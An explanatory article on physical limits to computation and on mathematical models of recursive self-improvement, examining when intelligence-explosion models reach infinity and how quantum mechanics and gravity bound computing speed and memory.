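# Physical limits on the speed of computation and on the growth of intelligence

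## What the question asks and the quantities it turns on

Computers and brains use energy, give off heat, take up space and pass signals between their parts, and the laws of physics constrain all of this. These constraints bear on the old argument in artificial intelligence (AI) that machines able to design better machines could improve repeatedly, perhaps faster each time. Some simple mathematical models of that process reach infinity at a finite date. No real machine can do so under the accepted laws of physics, so the improvement has to stop somewhere, but it could stop just above the human level or a billion times beyond it.

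The argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. No one did, but this does not affect the argument.

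"Unquestionably" is too strong. An explosion needs the design step to repeat many times, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) observes that Good left this repetition implicit. Researchers now call the repeated process recursive self-improvement. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical analysis of Good's argument, calls the assumption behind the repetition the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, a hundred generations multiply intelligence by nearly 14,000. Chalmers also described how the thesis could fail. If a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines keep improving forever but never get more than about 21%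 above where they started.

### Height, pace and acceleration

Discussions of the intelligence explosion often run together three questions: how high capability can go, how fast it can rise, and whether the rate of rise can itself increase without bound. Answering one settles little about the others. In Chalmers's case of shrinking gains, improvement never ends but stays under a low ceiling. Recent AI progress shows that growth can be very fast without becoming infinite at a finite date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The report multiplies yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, then rounds down to ten.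 Growth by a steady factor of ten each year is exponential, so effective compute would still be finite at every date.

Singular growth, meaning growth that would pass every finite level before some finite date, requires the time per round of improvement to shrink rapidly toward zero. Ord shows that even a fixed gain per round can then be enough, but that if rounds stay the same length, no increase in the gains can produce singular growth. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, points out that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next.

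The word "singularity" has added to the confusion because, as Chalmers notes, it has three uses. Loosely, it refers to any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. Strictly, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers himself uses it for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. Hardly anyone defends the strict sense as a forecast, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes it. Genewein and colleagues expect that in any finite system frictions would bend the growth curve into an S-shape long before the date of the singularity, and that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent.

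So it is fairly certain that acceleration cannot be unbounded. The serious disagreement is over how high growth can go and how fast. Ord stresses that a curve that heads for infinity can still describe a real process well across many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before it breaks down. Where it breaks down depends on the physical limits and on how short a round of improvement can become.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

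A machine can outdo a person by going through the same thoughts in less time, or by having thoughts that the person would never have had. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. A speed explosion, in which faster processors make for faster chip designers, could happen without an intelligence explosion, and vice versa.

Gains in speed and intelligence can reinforce each other, however. Chalmers imagines a machine that needs two years of its own subjective time to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. An outside observer would see the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, with infinitely many of them within four years. The rounds get shorter only because each machine is faster. If each were 10% more intelligent but no faster, and nothing else sped up the work, every round would take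 two years and intelligence would compound at 10% every two years. A physical limit on speed is therefore enough to keep intelligence from becoming infinite in a finite time in this version of the argument, even if intelligence has no limit of its own.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter took up the distinction in a reply to Chalmers, *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), and asked what a speed explosion would be like from the inside. Suppose someone speeds up a whole society of simulated minds along with their virtual world. The inhabitants would notice no change in themselves or each other. By their own clocks, a conversation would take as long as before, and a hard problem would take as much thought. They would notice a difference only if they looked at the physical world outside, which would seem to have slowed down.

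At a speed-up of a million, one second outside lasts eleven and a half days inside. A person outside who takes two seconds to answer a question keeps the society waiting for more than three weeks, and a week-long laboratory experiment takes about 19,000 years of its time. The society therefore gains much less than a factor of a million on any project that depends on the outside world, such as getting new chips from a factory. Hutter's thought experiment also requires signals between the minds to speed up as much as the minds do. If thought became a million times faster but messages crossed the machine no faster than before, the inhabitants would seem to one another to be much farther apart.

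Speed can still improve the quality of answers. Given a fixed deadline, the faster of two otherwise identical thinkers can check more options and will often give the better answer. A large workforce is a separate advantage, and Ord observes that much recent modelling is really about workforce size. The models track how efficiently AI software uses its computers, which determines how many AI workers a company can run. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion", and thinks we still lack a model of an actual intelligence explosion.

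Physical limits apply directly to the number of steps a machine can take and the energy those steps require. No known law of physics determines how much intelligence a given number of steps can produce. The size of a gain in intelligence also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if Good's argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. This is a reason to begin with quantities that engineers can measure.

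### Steps, energy and delay

An operation is one elementary step of computation, and writers on this subject count several kinds. A bit flip changes a two-valued digit from one value to the other. A bit erasure resets the digit to a fixed value without keeping a record of the old one. A synaptic event is the passage of one signal across the junction between two neurons. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers at a stated precision, such as 3.14 × 2.72. Counts of different kinds do not convert one for one, since a single FLOP can involve thousands of bit flips inside the chip.

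The stated precision matters more than it may seem. NVIDIA, the AI chip company, rates its Rubin processor at 33 trillion FLOP per second for numbers of 64 bits and at 35,000 trillion for numbers of 4 bits. The chip is the same, and the two figures are three orders of magnitude apart. (A millimeter and a kilometer are six orders of magnitude apart.)

Energy is measured in joules, and lifting an apple one meter takes about one joule. Power is the rate of energy use, and one watt is one joule per second. An LED bulb draws around 10 watts and an electric kettle 2,000 or more. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, as much as two such bulbs. Over a day that comes to 1.7 million joules, or about 410 food calories.

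Serial speed is the number of steps per second that a system can take when each step depends on the one before. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient* gives the example of returning a tennis serve, in which information has to travel from the eye to the brain, then to the spinal cord, then to the muscles. Throughput is the total number of operations per second, including those that run in parallel. The tennis player's retina has high throughput because many light-sensitive cells respond to the ball at once. Adding more of these cells would increase throughput, but the information would not reach the muscles any sooner.

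Latency is the delay between sending a signal or request and receiving the result. A van full of hard disks can carry more data per hour than most internet connections, but its latency is high because nobody can read the first file until the van arrives.

Good already distinguished serial speed from throughput. He expected computers' pulse rate to exceed the brain's by a factor of "say a million", but still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would need to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at the same time. A commenter under the forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts the clock of NVIDIA's H100 chip at 1,755 megahertz, or 0.57 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) per cycle, and the brain at one or two thousand cycles a second. The ratio between those rates is close to Good's million.

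NVIDIA specifies 40,000 Rubin processors for a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts per processor, including its share of the site's other equipment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the largest AI data center the group tracks. New Carlisle's computing hardware can draw somewhat more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average.

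| What | Approximate value | Against the brain |
|---|---|---|
| One step of a neuron | 0.5 to 1 millisecond | – |
| One clock cycle of an H100 chip | 0.57 nanoseconds | about a million times shorter |
| Power of a human brain | 20 watts | – |
| Power per Rubin processor, with overheads | 2,500 watts | 125 times as much |
| Power capacity of the New Carlisle data center | 1,037 megawatts | about 50 million times as much |

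The New Carlisle figure is an estimate of the power the hardware can draw, which may be more than it draws at a given moment. Epoch AI says such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The comparison of times needs more caution. The factor of a million compares a chip's clock cycle with the firing of a neuron, and should not be read as the ratio between the thinking speeds of a machine and a person. A neuron can combine signals from thousands of others in its few milliseconds, while a chip running a large AI model needs a great many cycles to produce one word.

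### Kinds of limit

Some limits come from the laws of nature. No signal can travel faster than light. Erasing a bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules of heat, a minimum called the Landauer limit. Engineers can design around such limits, for instance by erasing fewer bits, but they cannot change them.

Other limits are specific to a technology. Intel introduced its first processor with a 3-gigahertz clock in 2002, according to the forum post *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML*, and the H100 chip, released twenty years later, runs at little more than half that rate. The post, written by a self-described non-expert in machine learning, suggests that serial speed may have run into "fundamental limits". But the stall in clock rates is evidence about silicon transistors and the heat they give off, and a device that worked on some other principle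 could have a quite different ceiling. People also commonly make the reverse mistake of extending a trend in chip performance up to the limits of physics, as if nothing could stop it earlier.

Time and money also limit the growth of computing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the data center of that name in Memphis has cost $35.8 billion for 946 megawatts of computing hardware, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100 chips, and projects a cost of $58.0 billion for 1,531 megawatts in early 2027. The laws of physics allow a site ten times as large, but someone would have to pay for it, find the electricity and wait for it to be built. We can infer little from these limits about how high capability could eventually go, but they greatly affect how fast it grows, because a generation of AI that needs a new data center is delayed until that center is built.

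A growing system reaches the nearest limit first, so knowing the physical ceiling helps only modestly in forecasting the next ten years, and today's bottlenecks in chips or power are weak evidence of where that ceiling lies.

Claims about efficiency need similar care. Efficiency is the amount of something useful obtained per unit of something else, such as a joule, a liter, a second or a dollar, so a system can be efficient by one measure and inefficient by another. A container ship, for example, uses very little fuel per ton of freight but is too slow for an urgent parcel. AI chips involve a similar tradeoff. A datasheet from the hardware vendor PNY charts the performance of Rubin systems by the tokens (word fragments) per second that each user receives and the tokens per second that each megawatt yields. Processing many users' requests together produces more tokens per megawatt, but each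 user waits longer.

The claim that the brain is close to the best possible computer is incomplete without a measure of performance. A brain could be close to the limit in operations per joule and still take a million times as long as a chip to complete each step.

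## When a self-improving process would reach infinity in mathematical models

The simplest models of self-improvement treat capability as a single number, A, whose rate of growth depends only on its present value. Economists usually write the rule as

dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup>

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly present capability feeds back into further growth. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the curve has a vertical asymptote at a finite date, before which A passes every finite level.

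Suppose capability A starts at 1 and dA/dt = A²/4, with time in years. The solution is A = 4/(4 − t), so A is 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half, and it goes to infinity as t approaches four years. More generally, if dA/dt = kA<sup>r</sup> with r above 1, a process that starts at A<sub>0</sub> reaches infinity at t* = A<sub>0</sub><sup>1−r</sup>/(k(r − 1)), and each doubling takes 2<sup>−(r−1)</sup> times as long as the one before. With r = 1.1 that factor is 0.93, so the acceleration is mild. In this example A would still reach infinity, but after 40 years instead of four.

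Growth doesn't have to follow the power law exactly to reach infinity in a finite time. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if growth is always at least as fast as some power law with an exponent above 1, the process reaches infinity no later than the date the formula gives for that power law.

### Where the exponent comes from

Much of the recent modelling takes its exponent from semi-endogenous growth theory, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain technological progress. Its central equation is

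dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

where A is now the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is the return to adding researchers. It is below 1 if people who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, technology cannot grow even exponentially. Jones's explanation for the exponential growth of the past was that the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown exponentially too.

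AI could make the number of researchers depend on the technology itself. If AI systems do all the research, the workforce is the available computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A with which the software uses it, so L = CA. Ord substitutes this into Jones's equation and gets

dA/dt = δC<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

With computing power held constant, this is again the simple power law, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is greater than β, meaning the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of ideas slows it.

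Whether λ exceeds β is an empirical question. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) summarizes a working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, and concludes from preliminary evidence that the feedback could compress years of AI progress into months or less, despite diminishing returns. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the working paper's central estimates as 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these estimates, r is about 1.39, and each doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before.

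A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that twice as many researchers get 2.6 times as much done, whereas duplicated effort should keep the figure below two. In Ord's account of Jones's model, λ is at most 1. With λ = 1 and β = 1.01, r would be 0.99 and the model would not reach infinity. The comparison is crude, since a different λ would probably go with a different estimate of β, but it shows how much the result depends on λ, which nobody has measured well. Li and colleagues quote an estimate from the working paper that gives the ratio λ/β a 90% credible interval of 0.73 to 2.09. They fit a probability distribution to that interval for illustration, and about 74% of it lies above 1, the threshold for reaching infinity.

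### Growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite

In the power-law model, all growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a result of choosing a power law. Replace it with any function f, so that dA/dt = f(A). When growth has speed f(A), a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

If this integral is finite and f stays positive as A increases, the process reaches infinity at the date t*. If the integral is infinite, A is finite at every date. For f(A) = A²/4 and a starting value of 1, the integral is 4.

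For f(A) = A log A, the time to reach infinity is infinite. The growth is super-exponential, meaning that it eventually overtakes every exponential, but it has no vertical asymptote. A squares at regular intervals. If it starts at 10 and squares every year, it reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years it has 1,025 digits.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation to a power law for that reason, and doubted that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". The equation could also plausibly describe AI research. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues they can learn from, the total is A log A. But the range of functions between exponential and singular growth is narrow. A(log A)² already gives singular growth,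 and Ord concedes that a little duplication of effort could push a process out of the range.

The same integral can rule out an infinity. Jafari and colleagues propose translating limits on power, memory and communication into an upper bound on f. If the integral for that bound is infinite, the process cannot reach infinity in finite time, whatever the software does. This is the case, for instance, if the proportional growth rate f(A)/A stops rising at some level.

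### Improvement in rounds

A differential equation assumes that every gain immediately speeds up further gains. In AI development, a successor has to be designed, built and put to work before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this with the feedback howl between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 meters apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them. A continuous model can approximate such short steps with little error, but rounds of AI development can take months or years, which is long enough for the delay to matter.

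A process that improves in rounds of equal length cannot reach infinity in finite time, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The differential equation dA/dt = A² does reach infinity in finite time, but adding A² to the current level A in each round gives only doubly exponential growth, like that produced by dA/dt = A log A.

Ord then lets the rounds differ in length. Call the length of the nth round its generation time, T<sub>n</sub>, and the gain it brings ΔA<sub>n</sub>. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

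- The generation times T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + T<sub>3</sub> + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA<sub>1</sub> + ΔA<sub>2</sub> + ΔA<sub>3</sub> + … add up to infinity.

Without the first condition, only finitely many rounds happen before any date, and without the second, A stays below some finite bound even after infinitely many rounds. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish within a finite time, and A exceeds every finite level during those rounds.

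A singularity requires both conditions. If generation times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they approach zero but their sum is infinite, so no gains are large enough to produce a singularity. If they shrink as 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> instead, their sum is finite, and even gains that shrink as 1/n are enough because the sum of those gains is infinite.

These two cases also show that the classification can be a poor guide to practical speed. Both processes start at A = 1. In the first, each round multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>, an example from Ord. After four rounds, or about two units of time, A has more than 600 digits, yet its growth is not singular. In the second, A is only about 3 by then and won't reach infinity for nearly a hundred more units of time. The first process would reach any physical limit long before the second grew large.

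The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same threshold in models from 1999 and 2003, in which computers design faster computers. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the design times shrink as 1/n and there is no singularity. If it is n² times as fast, they shrink as 1/n², and all the generations together take less than 1.65 times as long as the first. Computer speed therefore does not have to improve exponentially for Moravec's model to reach infinity.

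### Why the doubling time misleads

Ord argues that the doubling time, which people who follow AI progress usually quote, is the wrong quantity for detecting a singularity. A doubling time combines the length of a round of self-improvement with the size of its gain.

If A starts at 2 and every eight-week round squares it, the first round takes A to 4, which is one doubling in eight weeks. The second takes it from 4 to 16, which is two doublings, or one every four weeks. The third brings four doublings, or one every two weeks. The doubling time halves each round, approaching zero, but A is finite after any number of weeks because the rounds never get shorter.

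A shrinking doubling time is good evidence that growth is faster than exponential. Finding out whether the growth could be singular requires looking at the generation time. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report theirs.

### What a fixed delay does

A continuous equation can also include the length of the feedback loop if current growth depends on capability at an earlier time. Li and colleagues apply this to the research model above. In their version, new ideas get harder to find as soon as the frontier advances, but an improvement enlarges the AI workforce only after a fixed deployment delay. They prove that any delay, however short, removes the infinity for every value of λ and β.

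With the central estimates for λ and β and no delay, the calibrated model reaches infinity after 16.65 months. With a three-month delay, growth is still extremely fast, and the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a thousandfold improvement becomes a millionfold one in about 6.4 months and a trillionfold one about 6.4 months later.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies the delay by tracking the effects of a small extra gain in capability. The gain makes later research more productive, but it also moves the work on to harder problems. Burtsev calls the ratio of the first effect to the second the reproduction number, R. The extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1.

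In the basic model, spending more on research speeds up both effects equally, so R stays the same. When R is above 1, more spending makes the extra gain grow faster, but only up to a rate of ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay before an improvement leads to better research. At that rate, the gain is multiplied by R once per delay. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the gain can at most double every six months, however much money and computing power go into the work. Developers could raise this limit only by shortening the delay or raising R.

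The formula holds for small departures from an existing path, so it does not limit total growth. Burtsev also measures capability on a logarithmic scale, where each additional unit multiplies research efficiency by a constant factor, so exponential growth in capability means doubly exponential growth in efficiency. The result is therefore consistent with that of Li and colleagues. In their model, R is the ratio λ/β, and the logarithm of A eventually grows at exactly the rate ln(R)/τ.

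Burtsev's simulations also include a ceiling, and research gets harder as capability approaches it. R then falls below 1 and the amplification stops, but capability can grow a lot before that happens. Without AI feedback, the simulated transition from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years. With the strongest feedback, it takes 0.45 years, slightly less than the half-year delay built into the simulation. The parameter values are illustrative, so these results are not forecasts, but they show that the transition can be fast even with a delay and a ceiling.

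### Solomonoff's infinity, with and without a floor

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff wrote down an early model of this kind. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered a community of computer scientists that includes machines. Let c be its size, starting at 1, and x the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. With money flowing into AI computers at a steady rate s,

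dc/dt = sx and d(ln x)/dt = (ln 2/4)c

The first equation describes buying more artificial scientists. The second is a version of Moore's law, the long-running trend of cheaper computing, in which the pace depends on how many scientists work on it. The original community doubles x every four years, and one twice as large would double it every two years.

If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community (s = 1), c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth 21 and a half. A budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times as long, mainly because the price of computing keeps falling. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, and remarked that infinities in science usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". Solomonoff thought the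 model did make it likely that the scientific community would become at least a hundred times as large within about 11 years.

Ord simplifies the example. Suppose that AI does all the work of improving computers, and that each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers. If the first doubling takes two years, each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in the earlier example of ever-faster machines, and computing speed reaches infinity at four years. It follows the curve A = 4/(4 − t) again, but in steps.

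The model reaches infinity only because its later doublings take almost no time. The thirtieth would take about a tenth of a second, and nobody could design, manufacture and install faster chips that quickly. If each doubling must take at least a week, the first seven are unaffected and take 206 weeks in total. The eighth, which would have taken under six days, takes a full week, as does every later one. Thirty doublings, which multiply speed by about a billion, then take 229 weeks instead of 208.

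| Shortest possible doubling | First billionfold gain | Next billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 208 weeks | about 0.1 second |
| 1 week | 229 weeks | 30 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 302 weeks | 120 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 884 weeks | 780 weeks |

A floor of one week on the doubling time removes the singularity but only slightly delays the first billionfold gain, which takes more than four years, five months longer than without the floor. Growth is then exponential, by a factor of 4.5 quadrillion a year. Any floor removes the infinity, but only a high one makes growth slow. If doublings cannot take less than half a year, the first billionfold gain needs 17 years. Later growth is then a factor of four a year, slower than the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues estimate for AI today.

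So the practical question is how long the shortest round takes, which has to be measured from the AI development cycle. The table also assumes that another doubling is always possible.

### Infinities that come from the choice of measure

A quantity in a model can become infinite even when nothing in the world does. For example, engineers often describe reliability by the mean time between failures. A machine that fails once in a million tasks has a mean of a million tasks between failures. If it stops failing altogether, the mean becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it completes rises only from 99.9999% to 100%. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. The early mathematics of black holes contained one at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates.

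The evaluation group METR's time horizon, one of the most popular measures of AI progress, rates a system by how long the tasks it can reliably complete would take a skilled person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind, however long, but the system could still lack abilities that the tasks do not test, such as creativity or learning from few examples. Infinite efficiency would have a similar weakness, since unlimited computing power might not help in fields with no clear way to score answers.

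Switching to a logarithmic scale does not change whether growth is singular. It can turn super-exponential growth into exponential growth, or exponential growth into linear, but it cannot turn an infinite value into a finite one. For example, the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of winning have improved exponentially. A false infinity arises only when converting between a measure that can rise forever and one that has a maximum.

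### The course of a finite explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. Some feedback loops take only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software scaffold that gives it tools and instructions. But if the model inside stays the same, such improvements will probably run out soon. Better methods for the main stage of training take months to develop and apply, and a successor to the most advanced chipmaking technology could take decades. AI might shorten each of these loops by a large factor, but each seems to need some minimum amount of time.

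If each round of self-improvement raises capability by about the same percentage, Ord expects growth to pass through four phases. At first people do the research and growth is exponential. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability nears some ceiling and levels off.

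If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth at the minimum round length would be linear. The last phase could also begin early, because an explosion might stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, well short of what physics permits. Even the resources of the solar system are finite, and growth beyond it is slow. Estimates of the ultimate ceiling therefore give only an upper bound on where an explosion ends.

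### How far to trust the curves

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), doubts that growth would keep accelerating for long enough to matter, because good ideas get harder to find, a process can go no faster than its slowest essential step, and physical constraints eventually limit growth. The research models already include the first effect as β, so it counts against singular growth only if β is at least as large as λ. The argument about slow steps is more damaging, because a model with a single quantity A has no slow steps. If research needs experiments that AI cannot speed up, those experiments will limit how fast it goes, however many AI researchers there are.

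A curve that fits a very long stretch of past growth can still fail as a forecast. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola, the curve that the power law produces for r above 1, to two thousand years of world population. The hyperbola reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026, but the population's growth rate peaked within a decade of the paper and has fallen since.

Ord warns more generally that no measurement over a finite range can settle whether growth is singular. The answer depends on an integral that extends to infinity, so slow growth at one level can be offset by faster growth at higher levels, or the reverse. Suppose a measure of intelligence, A, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. This resembles the start of hyperbolic growth, but if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e<sup>0.05t²</sup>,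 with t in months, which is finite at every date.

Jafari and colleagues are more hopeful about measurement. They propose to estimate the exponent from records of computing power and benchmark scores, and to raise an alarm if growth rises more than proportionally with capability. Such an estimate is evidence about the range it covers, as Ord would accept, but we cannot use it to determine whether the exponent will still be above 1 after another thousandfold increase.

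Even over a limited range, evidence of acceleration may come late. Li and colleagues consider an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it happens and must decide, with at most a 5% chance of error, whether growth is steadily exponential or accelerating at a known rate. If progress comes in improvements of 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months in their calibration and leaves about ten months before the infinity. If it comes in doublings, the observer needs nine, which take 17.3 months on average and leave less than two months. Real observers would do worse, because they don't know the rates in advance and see only some of the improvements.

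People who use hyperbolic models mostly accept all this and claim only that the models describe part of the process, as an exponential curve describes bacteria in a dish that has not yet filled up. A hyperbolic curve may fit for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capability. Ord adds that a successful model would explain why progress was speeding up, which an exponential curve fitted to the same data would not.

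The working paper by Chan and colleagues is an example of this limited use, treating the infinity as the point where the model fails. Its main calculation stops after nine doublings of software efficiency, a 512-fold gain that speeds up progress roughly tenfold. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and all nine take about 17. Infinitely many would take 19, so the doublings after the ninth add only about two months.

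The last of the nine doublings in efficiency has to happen in about 16 days. If every round of AI development took at least three months, each round at that stage would have to multiply efficiency more than fiftyfold to follow the curve.

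## How quantum mechanics and gravity limit speed and memory

A computer works by changing its physical state, and quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with a given amount of energy can change between fully distinguishable states. Physicists call two quantum states orthogonal if they do not overlap, and only then can a measurement tell them apart with certainty. A bit that flips from 0 to 1 moves between orthogonal states, so Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, treat such a move as the elementary step of a computation.

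Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that the move takes at least a time

t = πħ/2E = h/4E

Here E is the system's average energy, measured from its lowest possible energy, h is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10<sup>-34</sup> joule-seconds) and ħ is h/2π. For one joule the shortest time is 1.7 × 10<sup>-34</sup> seconds, which allows 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> flips per second. A flip need not use up the energy, so in principle the same joule can drive one flip after another.

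To prove this, we can write a quantum state as a combination of components that each have a definite energy, and picture each component as a clock hand that turns at a rate proportional to its energy. At the start, all the hands point the same way. The state becomes orthogonal to the original one when the hands, weighted by the size of their components, cancel out. If the average energy E is low, the hands turn too slowly to cancel soon. For a given E, the change is fastest when half the state is at the lowest energy and half is at 2E. One hand then stands still while the other makes half a turn, which takes h/4E.

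An older bound by Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm has the same form but uses the spread of the energy, ΔE, instead of the average. On its own, it would allow a system with very little energy to change arbitrarily fast if the spread were large enough, which Margolus and Levitin's theorem rules out.

A system can change state fastest when it alternates between two states. Margolus and Levitin also showed that a system passing through a long sequence of different states can change state at most half as fast, at a rate of 2E/h.

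### From one joule to one kilogram

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied the theorem to whole computers. If each operation needs a time of at least πħ/2E, a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd imagined an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter, in which all the mass is available as energy. By E = mc² that comes to 9.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, about the yield of a 21-megaton bomb, and the limit is

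2 × (9.0 × 10<sup>16</sup>)/(π × 1.05 × 10<sup>-34</sup>) ≈ 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second.

This total does not depend on how the computer divides its energy. Suppose it has one joule for its logic. A single gate (a device that performs one logical operation) with the whole joule could operate 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> times per second. A thousand gates would each have a thousandth of a joule and operate a thousandth as fast, so throughput would stay the same. But serial speed would fall, so a calculation in which each step depends on the one before would take a thousand times as long. Extra chips do raise the throughput of a real data center, because each chip adds to the total energy.

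Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962 of mc²/h, or about 1.36 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second for one kilogram. Lloyd's figure, 4mc²/h, is four times as high. A factor of two comes from Lloyd's use of the back-and-forth rate, since Margolus and Levitin's rate for long sequences would give 2mc²/h. The remaining factor of two comes from a different derivation. Bremermann combined E = mc² with Heisenberg's uncertainty relation between energy and time, and his result concerned the energy needed to communicate a bit. Margolus and Levitin directly calculated how fast a quantum state can evolve into an orthogonal one.

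Lloyd mentions criticism that Bremermann misinterpreted the uncertainty relation. According to Lloyd, the relation means that a state with a small spread in energy takes a long time to turn into a state distinguishable from it, not, as people often think, that measuring energy accurately takes a long time. Bremermann's number is still about the right size, and a factor of four hardly matters when real machines are dozens of orders of magnitude from the limit.

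### Memory, and what happens under compression

The largest entropy a system can have determines its largest memory, because a system with N distinguishable states can store log<sub>2</sub> N bits and entropy measures the logarithm of N. Lloyd estimated this limit for a one-liter computer with the energy equivalent of one kilogram of mass by treating its contents as light in thermal equilibrium at 590 million degrees. He got 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits, compared with about 10<sup>10</sup> for a laptop of the time. The estimate depends little on what the computer contains, since 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise it only tenfold.

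The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a more general limit. A system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-liter sphere, this is about 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits, far more than the hot light in Lloyd's laptop can store.

Compressing the laptop doesn't change its energy, so it still performs the same total number of operations per second. But it holds fewer bits, each bit can flip more often, and signals have less far to travel. In the one-liter version, each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> times per second, or roughly ten billion times while light crosses the machine. Its parts must therefore work almost independently, which suits only calculations that split into many separate pieces, so a smaller machine is better for serial work.

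A kilogram of matter can be compressed until it becomes a black hole, at a radius of 1.5 × 10<sup>-27</sup> meters. Black holes reach the Bekenstein bound exactly, and at this size the bound has fallen to 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, or about 4.8 petabytes. Each bit takes 7 × 10<sup>-35</sup> seconds to flip, which is longer than a signal needs to travel around the hole. Lloyd describes computation at this limit as entirely serial.

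| One kilogram in the form of | Operations per second | Bits | Operations per bit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atomic nucleus | 10<sup>40</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
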